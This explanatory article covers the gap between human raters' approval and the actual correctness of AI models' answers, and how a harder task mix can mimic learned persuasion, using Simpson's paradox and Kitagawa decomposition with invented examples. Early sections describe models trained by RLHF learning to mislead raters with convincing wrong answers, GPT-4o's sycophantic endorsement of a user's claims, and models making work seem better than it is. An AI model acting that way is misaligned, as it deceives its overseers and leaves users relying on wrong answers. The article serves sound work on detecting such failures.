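# Rising task difficulty and the gap between rater approval and correctness across AI model releases

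## What the approval–correctness gap measures and why it can widen

The approval–correctness gap is the difference between how often raters judge an AI model's answers to be correct and how often the answers are correct. The term applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Measuring the gap requires judging the same answers twice, once by raters and once by a more reliable check. If raters approve 75 answers in 100 and only 70 are right, the gap is 5 percentage points.

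If the gap between rater approval and correctness is wider for a newer release than for an older one, the newer model may have learned to convince raters. It may also have received harder problems, on which raters would have made more mistakes whoever wrote the answers. These explanations call for different responses, and the size of the gap does not show which one applies.

### Why training can reward looking right

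The suspicion that models learn to persuade comes from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, often by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The method is attractive because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

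RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution, determines the reward. Human preferences still have a role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of crowd workers who help improve the company's models.

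None of the three steps of RLHF requires anyone to establish whether an answer is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how the reward model scores it. The developer wants correct answers but can collect only a limited number of human ratings, so it trains the model on the reward model's scores.

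A rater who compares two wrong answers about a long document and cannot find the error in either has to choose on other grounds, perhaps a firmer tone, a quotation that seems to support the conclusion, or greater length. The reward model learns that pattern, and training then makes such answers more common, even if nobody intends this and the model has no plan to deceive. Being right helps an answer score well when raters can see errors, but when they cannot, a convincing wrong answer scores as well as a right one.

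Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class the problem as fundamental in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, meaning that developers could not fully overcome it without using a method other than RLHF. A related failure became public in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. Lambert writes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to sounding supportive or confident and too little to accuracy.

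This argument could fail because training optimises the model against a reward model, not against people. The model may therefore learn tricks that raise its score but look absurd to human readers, and these would not raise approval. For the model to learn persuasion, its tricks must work on both the reward model and people. Wen and colleagues expect some tricks to do so, since the reward model inherits the weaknesses of the people it imitates. They tested the idea in an experiment on fixed problems.

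### The rates

A rater is a person, or a model used in place of one, who judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the verified answer. The following table sorts 100 hypothetical answers by the rater's verdict and by the more reliable check.

| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| All answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |

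Five figures follow from it:

- The approval rate is the share of all answers that raters judge correct: 75 of 100, or 75%.
- The correctness rate is the share of all answers that are correct by the more reliable check: 70 of 100, or 70%.
- The approval–correctness gap is the approval rate minus the correctness rate: 5 percentage points.
- The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct: 12 of 30, or 40%.
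- The acceptance rate for correct answers is the share of correct answers that raters judge correct: 63 of 70, or 90%.

The gap equals the 12 wrong answers that raters approved minus the 7 correct answers that they rejected. These two kinds of mistake offset each other, so a small gap doesn't prove that raters were careful. If they had rejected 12 correct answers instead of 7, the gap would have been zero despite 24 mistakes. The gap can also widen when raters make fewer mistakes. If they had approved all 70 correct answers and the same 12 wrong ones, it would have grown from 5 points to 12.

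The false approval rate is a closer measure of persuasion because it covers only wrong answers. The share of approved answers that are wrong is a different figure, 12 of 75, or 16%. It matters most to someone who acts on the answers raters approve.

### Hard to solve and hard to check

Solving difficulty is how hard a problem is to answer correctly. Checking difficulty is how hard it is to tell whether a given answer is correct. A problem can be very hard to solve but very easy to check, or the reverse.

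Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to solve. A solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, which takes a long time, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes.

Nutritional supplements with a real benefit are hard to make, and it is also hard to find out whether a particular product works. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, discusses them in the 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Evaluating supplements requires expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and low-quality products often flood such markets. Sellers make money whether or not the pills work. Similarly, a model rewarded for approval can receive that reward whether or not its answers are correct.

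How hard an answer is to check also depends on what the checker has available. Wei observes that a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial to check with the answer key, and that a good set of test cases spares a reviewer the tedious work of reading code. Analysts can measure the gap because they have an answer key or tests that the raters lacked. But the problems that are hardest to check often have no answer key, so the gap is least well known on the problems where it is likely to be widest.

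When tasks are harder to solve, answers move from the table's correct row to its wrong row, and when answers are harder to check, wrong answers move from the rejected column to the approved column. A batch of very hard Sudokus would produce many wrong answers but few, if any, false approvals, while questions about whether supplements work would produce many of both.

### Five explanations of a widening gap

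The gap between approval and correctness can widen from an older release to a newer one for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

The simplest explanation for a wider gap between rater approval and correctness is a harder task mix. The overall gap is an average weighted by the proportion of easy and hard problems among the answers raters see. For this explanation to hold, the newer release must have been given a larger share of hard problems, and the gap must be wider on hard problems than on easy ones. The overall gap can then widen even if the model writes the same way as before.

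Errors on the same problems may also have become subtler. Wei mentions the addition of two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to do. A rater will reject an 850-digit answer at a glance, but will miss a single wrong digit in the middle unless they redo much of the sum. A more capable model may stop making the first kind of error and still make the second. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes ChatGPT's mistakes becoming subtler as it becomes more accurate. This can explain the widening only if the newer model's wrong answers are harder to recognise on an unchanged set of problems, and greater capability is the reason.

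Learned convincingness is a rise in false approvals caused by training that rewarded approval. It explains the wider gap only if the newer model gets more false approvals than an equally capable model trained without that reward would get from the same raters on the same problems. Giving both releases identical problems is not enough to show this, because subtler errors from the newer model would also raise its false approval rate.

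A change of raters could also explain the widening, but only if those who judged the newer release were more inclined to approve, whether because of their skill, time, instructions, pay or tools. Casper and colleagues point out that paying raters per example encourages them to cut corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots. Changes like these can also narrow the gap. In 2024, OpenAI was beginning to give its raters critiques written by a model called CriticGPT to help them find errors. If raters get better tools just as the model becomes more persuasive, the gap may stay the same despite the increase in persuasion.

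The last possibility is that the reference answers have become less reliable. This would explain the widening only if more correct answers were wrongly marked as incorrect for the newer release than for the older one. Suppose that 5 of the 12 false approvals in the table were actually correct answers. The true correctness rate would then be 75%, the same as the approval rate. Such errors are a realistic worry for difficult material. Wen and colleagues note that the standard of correctness typically comes from experts working without a time limit, often several of them together, and is too expensive to apply at scale. An analyst who uses a cheaper check may mistake errors in the reference answers for errors by the raters.

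### Difficulty as a confound

Rising task difficulty could be a confound, meaning that its effect on the gap could be mistaken for the effect of training that rewards approval. If people bring harder problems to better models, difficulty rises from release to release, as the amount of such training may also do. If harder problems also have wider gaps, the overall gap will grow even when training has taught the model nothing about persuasion.

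A change in the task mix can explain a difference in the approval–correctness gap between two releases only if the releases answered different problems and the gap is wider on hard problems than on easy ones. Changes in the raters or the answer key can also confound the comparison.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 Redwood Research blog post based mostly on one author's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, shows how hard it is to separate these things. The author's impression is that AI systems are getting better at making their work seem good faster than they are getting better at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. The author mainly attributes this to the way training grades such work, which would make it a case of learned convincingness. But the author also uses the models mostly on very difficult or hard-to-check tasks, and says that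 for many of the examples it is unclear how much reflects misalignment and how much a lack of capability. The explanation may well be right, but an impression formed on those tasks is weak evidence for it, because a reader would also tend to overrate honest but mistaken work on them.

A developer that mistakes a harder task mix for learned persuasion may delay a release or rework a training method that was doing no harm. Meanwhile, the raters, who needed more time or better tools, keep approving wrong answers. A wrong answer is just as bad for a user who relies on it when the gap comes from harder tasks rather than from the model's training.

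The harm from a missed warning can grow over time. If a developer attributes the widening gap to harder problems when the model has learned to convince raters, the false approvals enter the next round of preference data and shape the next reward model. Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* explains why this would matter more as models improve. Much of today's work on keeping models in line with human intentions depends on people being able to read and understand what the models produce, and Leike expects many current approaches to fail in the same way once people can't. Redwood Research makes a related point about safety research, much of which is hard to check and which people may soon have to entrust largely to AI systems.

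A missed warning is probably harder to discover afterwards than a false alarm. An analyst can identify a false alarm by rechecking the task mix, but a developer that judges its models by approval will see only good ratings when it misses a warning.

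## How a harder task mix widens the gap with no change in persuasion

Three rates determine the approval–correctness gap. Let c be the correctness rate, f the false approval rate and s the acceptance rate for correct answers. The approval rate is then cs + (1 − c)f, and subtracting c from it gives:

gap = (1 − c)f − c(1 − s)

For the 100 answers tabulated earlier, c is 0.70, f is 0.40 and s is 0.90. The first term, the share of answers that were wrong but that raters approved, is 0.12. The second, the share that were correct but that raters rejected, is 0.07.

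*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the approval rate when language models grade other models' answers. It uses the terms of medical testing, in which s is the judge's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. Its main point is that the gap depends on correctness even when the judge's error rates stay fixed, which is easier to see when the gap is written as f − c(f + 1 − s). With f at 0.30 and s at 0.90, the gap is zero when 75% of answers are correct. The same judge overrates a model that gets 50% of its answers right by 10 percentage points and underrates one that gets 90% right by 6 points.

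Starting from the values in the earlier table, a change of 10 percentage points in each rate has these effects:

- If correctness falls from 70% to 60%, the gap widens by 5 points.
- If the false approval rate rises from 40% to 50%, the gap widens by 3 points, because only 30% of the answers are wrong.
- If the acceptance rate for correct answers falls from 90% to 80%, the gap narrows by 7 points, because 70% of the answers are correct.

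Harder problems may cause all three changes at once, and the last one works against the other two. A rater who can't follow a long proof may reject it even though it is correct. Suppose a model gets 60% of easier problems and 50% of harder ones right, and raters approve 30% of its wrong answers on both. If they approve 95% of correct answers on the easier problems but only 75% on the harder ones, the gap is 9 points on the easier problems and 2.5 points on the harder ones. Harder problems can therefore narrow the gap if raters are sceptical enough.

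### Two releases and two kinds of problem

In this invented example, the gap widens from one release to the next even though raters judge both releases the same way. On easy problems, they approve 30% of wrong answers and 95% of correct ones. On hard problems, they approve 50% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones.

For the older release, 80% of the problems are easy and 20% are hard. It gets 80% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right. The newer release does better on both, getting 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones right, but only 40% of its problems are easy. The table gives the results for 1,000 answers from each release.

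| | Answers | Correct | Wrong but approved | Correct but rejected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older release, easy | 800 | 640 | 48 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Older release, hard | 200 | 60 | 70 | 9 | 30.5 |
| Older release, all | 1,000 | 700 | 118 | 41 | 7.7 |
| Newer release, easy | 400 | 360 | 12 | 18 | −1.5 |
| Newer release, hard | 600 | 300 | 150 | 45 | 17.5 |
| Newer release, all | 1,000 | 660 | 162 | 63 | 9.9 |

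The older release's 200 answers to hard problems show how to calculate each row. Of these answers, 60 are correct and 140 are wrong. Raters approve half of the wrong answers (70) and reject 15% of the correct ones (9). Approvals therefore exceed correct answers by 61, which is 30.5% of the 200 answers.

From the older release to the newer one, the gap falls from 2.0 to −1.5 points on easy problems and from 30.5 to 17.5 points on hard ones. (A negative gap means that raters wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly approve.) But the overall gap rises from 7.7 to 9.9 points, because the newer release answers three times as many hard problems, where the gap is still much wider than on easy ones.

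The model has become better at both kinds of problem and no more persuasive on either. But overall correctness fell from 70% to 66% while approval fell only from 77.7% to 75.9%, and those figures alone make it look as if the model has become worse at its work and better at making the work seem right.

The gap is wider on hard problems than on easy ones in large part because more of the answers are wrong. For the older release, lowering correctness from 80% to 30% would widen the gap from 2.0 to 19.5 points even if raters checked hard problems as well as easy ones. But on hard problems raters approve 50% of wrong answers, a higher rate than on easy ones, which brings the gap to 33.5 points. They also reject more correct answers, which reduces it to 30.5.

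A harder mix can therefore widen the gap even if raters check hard problems as well as easy ones. If they had applied their error rates for easy problems to everything, the overall gap in the example would still have grown from 5.5 to 6.9 points, but only because overall correctness fell. When raters have the same error rates on every problem, the gap depends only on overall correctness and narrows as correctness rises. So if a newer release has a wider gap but is correct at least as often as its predecessor, a harder mix can explain the widening only if raters approve a larger share of wrong answers on hard problems than on easy ones.

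### Simpson's paradox

The example is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in the whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reports that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share who died was higher in China. Italy's patients were older, and older patients were more likely to die. Problem difficulty has the same role in the comparison of releases as age has here.

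Simpson's paradox is usually described for rates, such as the share of patients who die, but it also applies to the gap. The gap is the average score when each wrong answer that raters approve counts as 1, each correct answer that they reject counts as −1, and every other answer counts as 0. Like any average, it depends on how many answers come from each group.

If both releases received the same mix, a gap that narrowed in both groups would also have narrowed overall. A different mix doesn't necessarily widen it. In the example, the share of hard problems has to rise from 20% to more than 48% before the newer release's overall gap exceeds the older one's. Whether real releases have seen shifts that large depends on what their users ask of them. If the newer release's gap on hard problems had been below 2 points, no mix could have made its overall gap wider than that of the older release,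 whose gap was at least 2 points in both groups.

Complete reversals may be uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations in which they appeared in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. This is only weak reassurance, because successive releases are not random tables. If better models attract harder problems, the mix shifts in the same direction each time. Even without a reversal, a shift in the mix can make a small rise within each group look like a large one.

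Pooled figures can hide deterioration as well as improvement. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. Results pooled across all contexts showed no sign of this, but in ambiguous contexts bias became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Similarly, a steady overall gap could hide a widening gap on hard problems if a newer release received more easy ones.

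### Splitting the rise into two parts

The sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate such effects in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their age distributions and how much from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe the method and how it relates to a regression technique that two economists developed independently in 1973. Kitagawa's version needs only each group's size and rate, so an analyst can apply it without individual records.

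For the approval–correctness gap, the two parts are:

- **Task mix:** for each group of problems, multiply the change in its share by the average of the two releases' gaps in that group, then add up the results.
- **Changes within groups:** for each group, multiply the change in its gap by the average of its shares in the two releases, then add up the results.

In the example, the share of easy problems falls by 40 points and the share of hard problems rises by 40 points. The average gap is 0.25 points on easy problems and 24 points on hard ones. The change in task mix therefore adds −0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 24 = 9.5 points to the gap.

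Within the groups, the gap falls by 3.5 points on easy problems, whose average share is 60%, and by 13 points on hard problems, whose average share is 40%. Together, these declines contribute 0.6 × (−3.5) + 0.4 × (−13), or −7.3 points. Adding the 9.5 points from the change in mix gives the observed rise of 2.2 points. The change in mix therefore more than accounts for the rise, and the gap would have widened much further without the improvement within the groups.

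Researchers use the method on medical data for much the same purpose. In *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, Bergeron-Boucher, Oeppen and colleagues (2019) compared two Danish regions where five-year breast cancer survival differed by 4.1 percentage points. Differences in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis accounted for 27% of this gap, and differences in survival among women of the same age and at the same stage accounted for 44%. They also repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the patients to estimate how much each part could vary by chance. An analyst of real ratings would need to do the same, because the shares and gaps are estimated from a limited number of answers.

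The size of each part also depends on which release supplies the weights. Kitagawa's averages fall halfway between two other reasonable choices:

| Weights | Task mix | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older release's gaps, newer release's mix | +11.4 | −9.2 | +2.2 |
| Newer release's gaps, older release's mix | +7.6 | −5.4 | +2.2 |
| Averages of the two | +9.5 | −7.3 | +2.2 |

All three rows support the same conclusion here, but in other data they can disagree. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) used the economists' version of the method to split the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 subsets of data about intensive-care patients. With ordinary linear regression, changing which sex served as the reference reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 of the subsets, although the reversal was statistically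 significant in only 2. More complex models produced more reversals. They recommend reporting the results with each group as the reference, because averaging a positive and a negative figure hides the disagreement.

With two groups of problems, the sign of the mix's contribution depends on which release supplies the weights if the gap is wider on hard problems for one release and wider on easy problems for the other. This could happen if raters became so wary of hard problems that they rejected many of the newer release's correct answers. In the example, the gap is wider on hard problems for both releases, so a shift towards them widens the overall gap whichever release supplies the weights.

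### Why the false approval rate has the same problem

Using the false approval rate instead of the gap does not remove the effect of the task mix, because the pooled rate also rises in the example. Raters approve 118 of the older release's 300 wrong answers (39%) and 162 of the newer release's 340 (48%), even though the rate for both releases is 30% on easy problems and 50% on hard ones.

The increase comes entirely from a larger share of the wrong answers being on hard problems. Hard problems account for 140 of the older release's 300 wrong answers (47%) and 300 of the newer release's 340 (88%), so the pooled rate moves towards the 50% rate for hard problems.

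In this pattern, a relationship appears in the combined data but in none of the subgroups. It is named after the statistician Udny Yule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a special case of Simpson's paradox. For example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake with a headache, but the relationship disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before. Similarly, raters are more likely to approve the newer release's wrong answers than the older release's, but the difference disappears among problems of the same difficulty.

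Giving both releases the same mix doesn't fully remove the distortion in the pooled false approval rate. Suppose the newer release had received the older one's 800 easy and 200 hard problems. It would have made 80 mistakes on the easy problems and 100 on the hard ones, and raters would have approved 74 of the 180, or 41%. That is still above the older release's 39%, because the newer release eliminated half of the mistakes on easy problems but less than a third of those on hard ones. The overall gap, meanwhile, would have fallen from 7.7 to 2.3 points. The pooled false approval rate can thus rise on identical problems because a model has improved more on the easier ones.

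A harder task mix also raises the share of approved answers that are wrong. That share falls from 7% to 3% on easy problems and from 58% to 37% on hard ones, yet rises from 15% to 21% overall. The overall rise is real, but it isn't evidence that the model has become more persuasive.

### What the split cannot say

Kitagawa's method splits the difference between two averages into two parts, but it doesn't identify what caused either part. Two 2026 disease studies that use such methods state this limit. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* describes its split as arithmetic that does not by itself identify any biological or clinical mechanism. In *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023*, the part that comes from changing rates at the same age may reflect changes in exposure, detection, registration or treatment.

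Between AI releases, the gap within a group may change because of the model's correctness, subtler errors, training that rewarded approval, different raters or faulty reference answers. These causes can offset one another. In the example, the gap on hard problems falls to 17.5 points because correctness rises to 50% while the false approval rate stays at 50%. The gap would be the same if correctness had risen to 60% and the false approval rate to 66%. So the gap can narrow in every group even if the model has learned to be more convincing, and an analyst also has to check the false approval rate in each group.

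Even then, raters' error rates may differ between two models for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models judge answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The gap between approval and correctness was therefore more than 17 points wider for Qwen than for Gemma, on the same questions and with the same judge. The two models come from different developers and aren't successive releases, and the comparison doesn't show why the judge's error rates differed so much between them.

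The groups may also be too coarse. Suppose the hard problems are of two kinds, and raters approve 40% of wrong answers to the moderately hard ones and 60% to the very hard ones. If the older release's wrong answers are evenly divided between the two kinds, its false approval rate on hard problems is 50%. If three quarters of the newer release's wrong answers are to very hard problems, its rate is 55%. An analyst who had only the labels "easy" and "hard" would see an increase within the hard group and might attribute it to persuasion, even though only the mix of hard problems the model got wrong had changed.

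A group's average can stay stable while individual results within it change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tested how changes to an automatic judge affected results on Arena-Hard, a set of prompts for comparing language models. Changing the judging criteria moved the overall score by only 0.49 points but altered the outcome on 26.9% of prompts. Most of those changes came from the judge's ordinary inconsistency, since repeating the original setup also changed many outcomes. The share of prompts with changed outcomes was 6.7 percentage points higher under the new criteria than when the original setup was repeated.

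Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting the results within each group, and then combining them. Finer groups of problems would leave less room for hidden shifts in difficulty, but each would contain fewer wrong answers from which to estimate the false approval rate. In the example, the newer release makes only 40 mistakes on its 400 easy problems. If these were split evenly among four narrower groups, each group would have 10 mistakes, and changing one verdict would move its false approval rate by 10 percentage points.

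## Whether newer releases are given harder problems

The task-mix explanation holds only if newer releases answer harder problems. That could happen because people bring harder work to a better model, because the model declines fewer of the hard questions it receives, or because evaluators replace a test that has become too easy. When people choose the tasks, whether difficulty rises or falls depends on the product. Tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, have become more demanding, while conversations in the company's chat app have become slightly simpler.

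### Prompts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one without an answer key. The site's records therefore show what kinds of problems ordinary raters face. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, report a consistent rise in the share of prompts from more complex categories, such as mathematics, coding and conversations with several turns. Their source is a 2024 post by the site's organisers, and they give no percentages.

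Later figures agree only in part. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, 37% of new prompts counted as hard, 26% involved coding, 18% belonged to multi-turn conversations and 7% were mathematical, with some prompts in more than one category. The shares of hard prompts and coding had grown substantially, but those of mathematics and creative writing had shrunk. The share of prompts that test instruction following had also shrunk, which the organisation, now called Arena, attributes to stricter labelling. Whether prompts appear to be getting harder or easier therefore depends on whether coding or mathematics is used as the sign of difficulty.

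The organisers may have caused some of the shift. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) invited visitors to contribute more challenging prompts. It also announced a filter for repeated prompts, such as the greetings that many first-time visitors type. Either step could raise the measured share of hard prompts even if better models had no effect on what people ask. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so its records would largely miss a move towards very long tasks.

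Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A question is no harder in Russian than in English, but different people judge the answers, and they may be more or less inclined to approve them.

These shifts matter more because older models drop out. Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues examined, the site had almost stopped showing 205 to visitors, so the votes for an older release come mostly from prompts from its own time. They simulated this effect with four invented models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. As the contests moved from the first kind to the second, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking of all four. An older release's approval and correctness rates may likewise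 reflect a mix of problems that people no longer bring.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared earlier prompts with later ones without first sorting them by topic. They used WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They divided the English opening prompts into 12 consecutive periods and measured the similarity between periods using MAUVE, which is close to 0 for very different sets of text and close to 1 for very similar ones.

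The average MAUVE score, which is lower when two sets of prompts are less alike, was 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. Prompts therefore changed over the year, but much less than they varied by location. Prompts could change more for a release that attracts users in new countries than for one that keeps the same users for a year. The score doesn't measure difficulty, and it would also fall if prompts became easier.

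### Work that people bring to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, in which a Claude model labels anonymised conversations. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) studied a million conversations in the Claude.ai chat app and a million exchanges through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. All took place in November 2025.

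In the API data, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The success rate fell below 50% at about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly, and the trend line would reach 50% at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in a conversation can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. So if newer releases receive longer tasks, more of their answers will probably be wrong, especially when nobody intervenes.

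Claude itself estimated how long each task would take and judged whether the task had succeeded, so these figures are closer to approval rates than to correctness rates. If Claude misses more errors in long tasks than in short ones, correctness falls more steeply with task length than the figures show.

People also chose their tasks. Appel and colleagues warn that success rates in such data may not improve with better models, because users may give a new model harder versions of similar tasks. The task-mix explanation requires this behaviour, but they raise it only as a possibility and do not measure it.

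The choices of paying users offer some support. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the index, found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of models, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. For every extra $10 an hour that workers normally earn for a task, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points in the API.

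The effect is modest in the chat app, where a task worth $50 more an hour would be 7.5 percentage points more likely to go to Opus. The comparison is also between models that were available at the same time. If a new release replaces the old one for everybody, it gets both the easy and the hard tasks, and this sorting does not occur.

Anthropic's figures on whether tasks have become harder over time are mixed. *Learning curves* covers Claude.ai. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in Claude Code, where Claude writes and runs software. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) covers 200,000 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code.

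| Records | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, January 2025 to February 2026 | Average US hourly wage for the task | $49.30 | $47.90 |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Years of education needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026 | Estimated value of the average session (October = 100) | 100 | 127 |
| Claude Code at Anthropic, February to August 2025 | Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

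The average wage on Claude.ai fell mainly because people asked more simple factual questions, such as sports results and the weather, and because coding moved to the API, where the average rose. Programmers who switch from Claude.ai to the API may therefore make the mix of tasks look easier on the first and harder on the second, even if their work stays the same. Other signs of simpler tasks on Claude.ai were slight. For example, the time a person would need to do the average task alone fell by about two minutes, from roughly three hours. However, the tasks were also slightly less likely to be ones a person could do without AI, which suggests they were harder.

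Some of the causes were unrelated to the models. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on break, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The February sample also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst comparing the November and February ratings could find that the newer release was given easier tasks and attribute this to the model rather than to the advertising.

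Newcomers can also hide a trend among established users. Prompts from people who had used Claude for a year longer required almost one more year of schooling to understand. If people bring harder work as they gain experience, the average can still fall when enough beginners join, which would be another case of Simpson's paradox. The figures do not establish that individuals change in this way, because Anthropic compared people who had signed up at different times, and early users may always have been more technical. The data also omit people who tried Claude and gave up. The June 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) still found that the most recent users brought tasks that command lower wages.

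The strongest evidence for harder work comes from Claude Code. Anthropic estimates the value of a session as what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. This value rose by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it, so the overall increase did not come only from people moving to more valuable kinds of work. Anthropic describes its price estimates as coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

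During the same months, a growing share of the Claude Code sessions that produced code met a strict standard for success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed code. More valuable work therefore did not lead to more failures, so a harder mix of problems could have widened the gap between approval and correctness here only if raters missed more of the errors in hard problems.

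Anthropic's staff moved from tasks like fixing Python import errors to tasks like building caching systems, which store data for faster access. On average, Claude's longest run of consecutive actions in a transcript also rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1, so staff had fewer chances to notice a mistake before Claude finished. These staff are enthusiastic early users at the company that makes the model, and Anthropic cautions that the findings probably do not apply elsewhere.

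A developer therefore cannot assume that its newest release received the hardest problems. Even for Claude, the direction of the difficulty trend across releases depends on whether the ratings come from the chat app or Claude Code. A developer can find out only by comparing the problems behind each release's ratings.

### Questions that models decline

A newer release can answer a larger share of hard problems than its predecessor even if both receive the same problems. For example, two releases might each receive 500 easy and 500 hard problems and answer all the easy ones. If the older release declines 300 of the hard problems and the newer one only 50, hard problems make up 29% of the older release's answers (200 of 700) and 47% of the newer one's (450 of 950).

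Suppose also that both releases have the same gaps as the older release in the earlier example, 2.0 points on easy problems and 30.5 points on hard ones. The overall gap rises from 10.1 to 15.5 points, although neither the raters nor the quality of the answers has changed. The true increase could be larger, because if the older release declined the problems it was least likely to solve, the newer one will make more mistakes on those than on other hard problems.

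The size of the change also depends on how analysts count declined questions. These don't count as correct and normally aren't approved, so they add nothing to the difference between approvals and correct answers. If analysts leave them out, the gap rises by 5.4 points. If they divide by all 1,000 questions, it rises by 7.6 points, from 7.1 to 14.7.

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that newer models avoided fewer questions, but their study predates the 2025 and 2026 releases. The trend could reverse, because developers can train a model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong. A newer release trained this way would answer an easier mix of questions than its predecessor.

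Analysts also need to separate admissions of ignorance from safety refusals. A model that stops refusing harmless questions about household chemicals will answer more questions, but not necessarily harder ones.

### Tests that evaluators replace

When most models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, evaluators can no longer use it to tell the models apart, so they look for a harder test. Chatbot Arena's organisers made Arena-Hard by selecting 500 challenging prompts based on qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. An analyst who compared an older release's results on ordinary Arena prompts with a newer release's results on Arena-Hard would be measuring them on different problems.

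A new benchmark may differ from the old one in more than difficulty. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check solutions to a set of software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

These flaws affect the gap in opposite ways. Familiar problems raise correctness, which tends to narrow the gap, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look wider than it is. Moving to new problems with sounder tests removes both distortions, so the gap could widen or narrow even if the new problems were as hard as the old ones.

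Newer tests may also define success differently. A change to a program can pass every automated test but still be unacceptable to the project's maintainer, for instance because it is hard to maintain. Counting such changes as wrong lowers the correctness rate even if the answers are identical. Raters have many more chances to approve a wrong answer when half of the answers fail than when nearly all of them pass.

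The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Appel and colleagues cite horizons on METR's software tasks of about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later in 2025.

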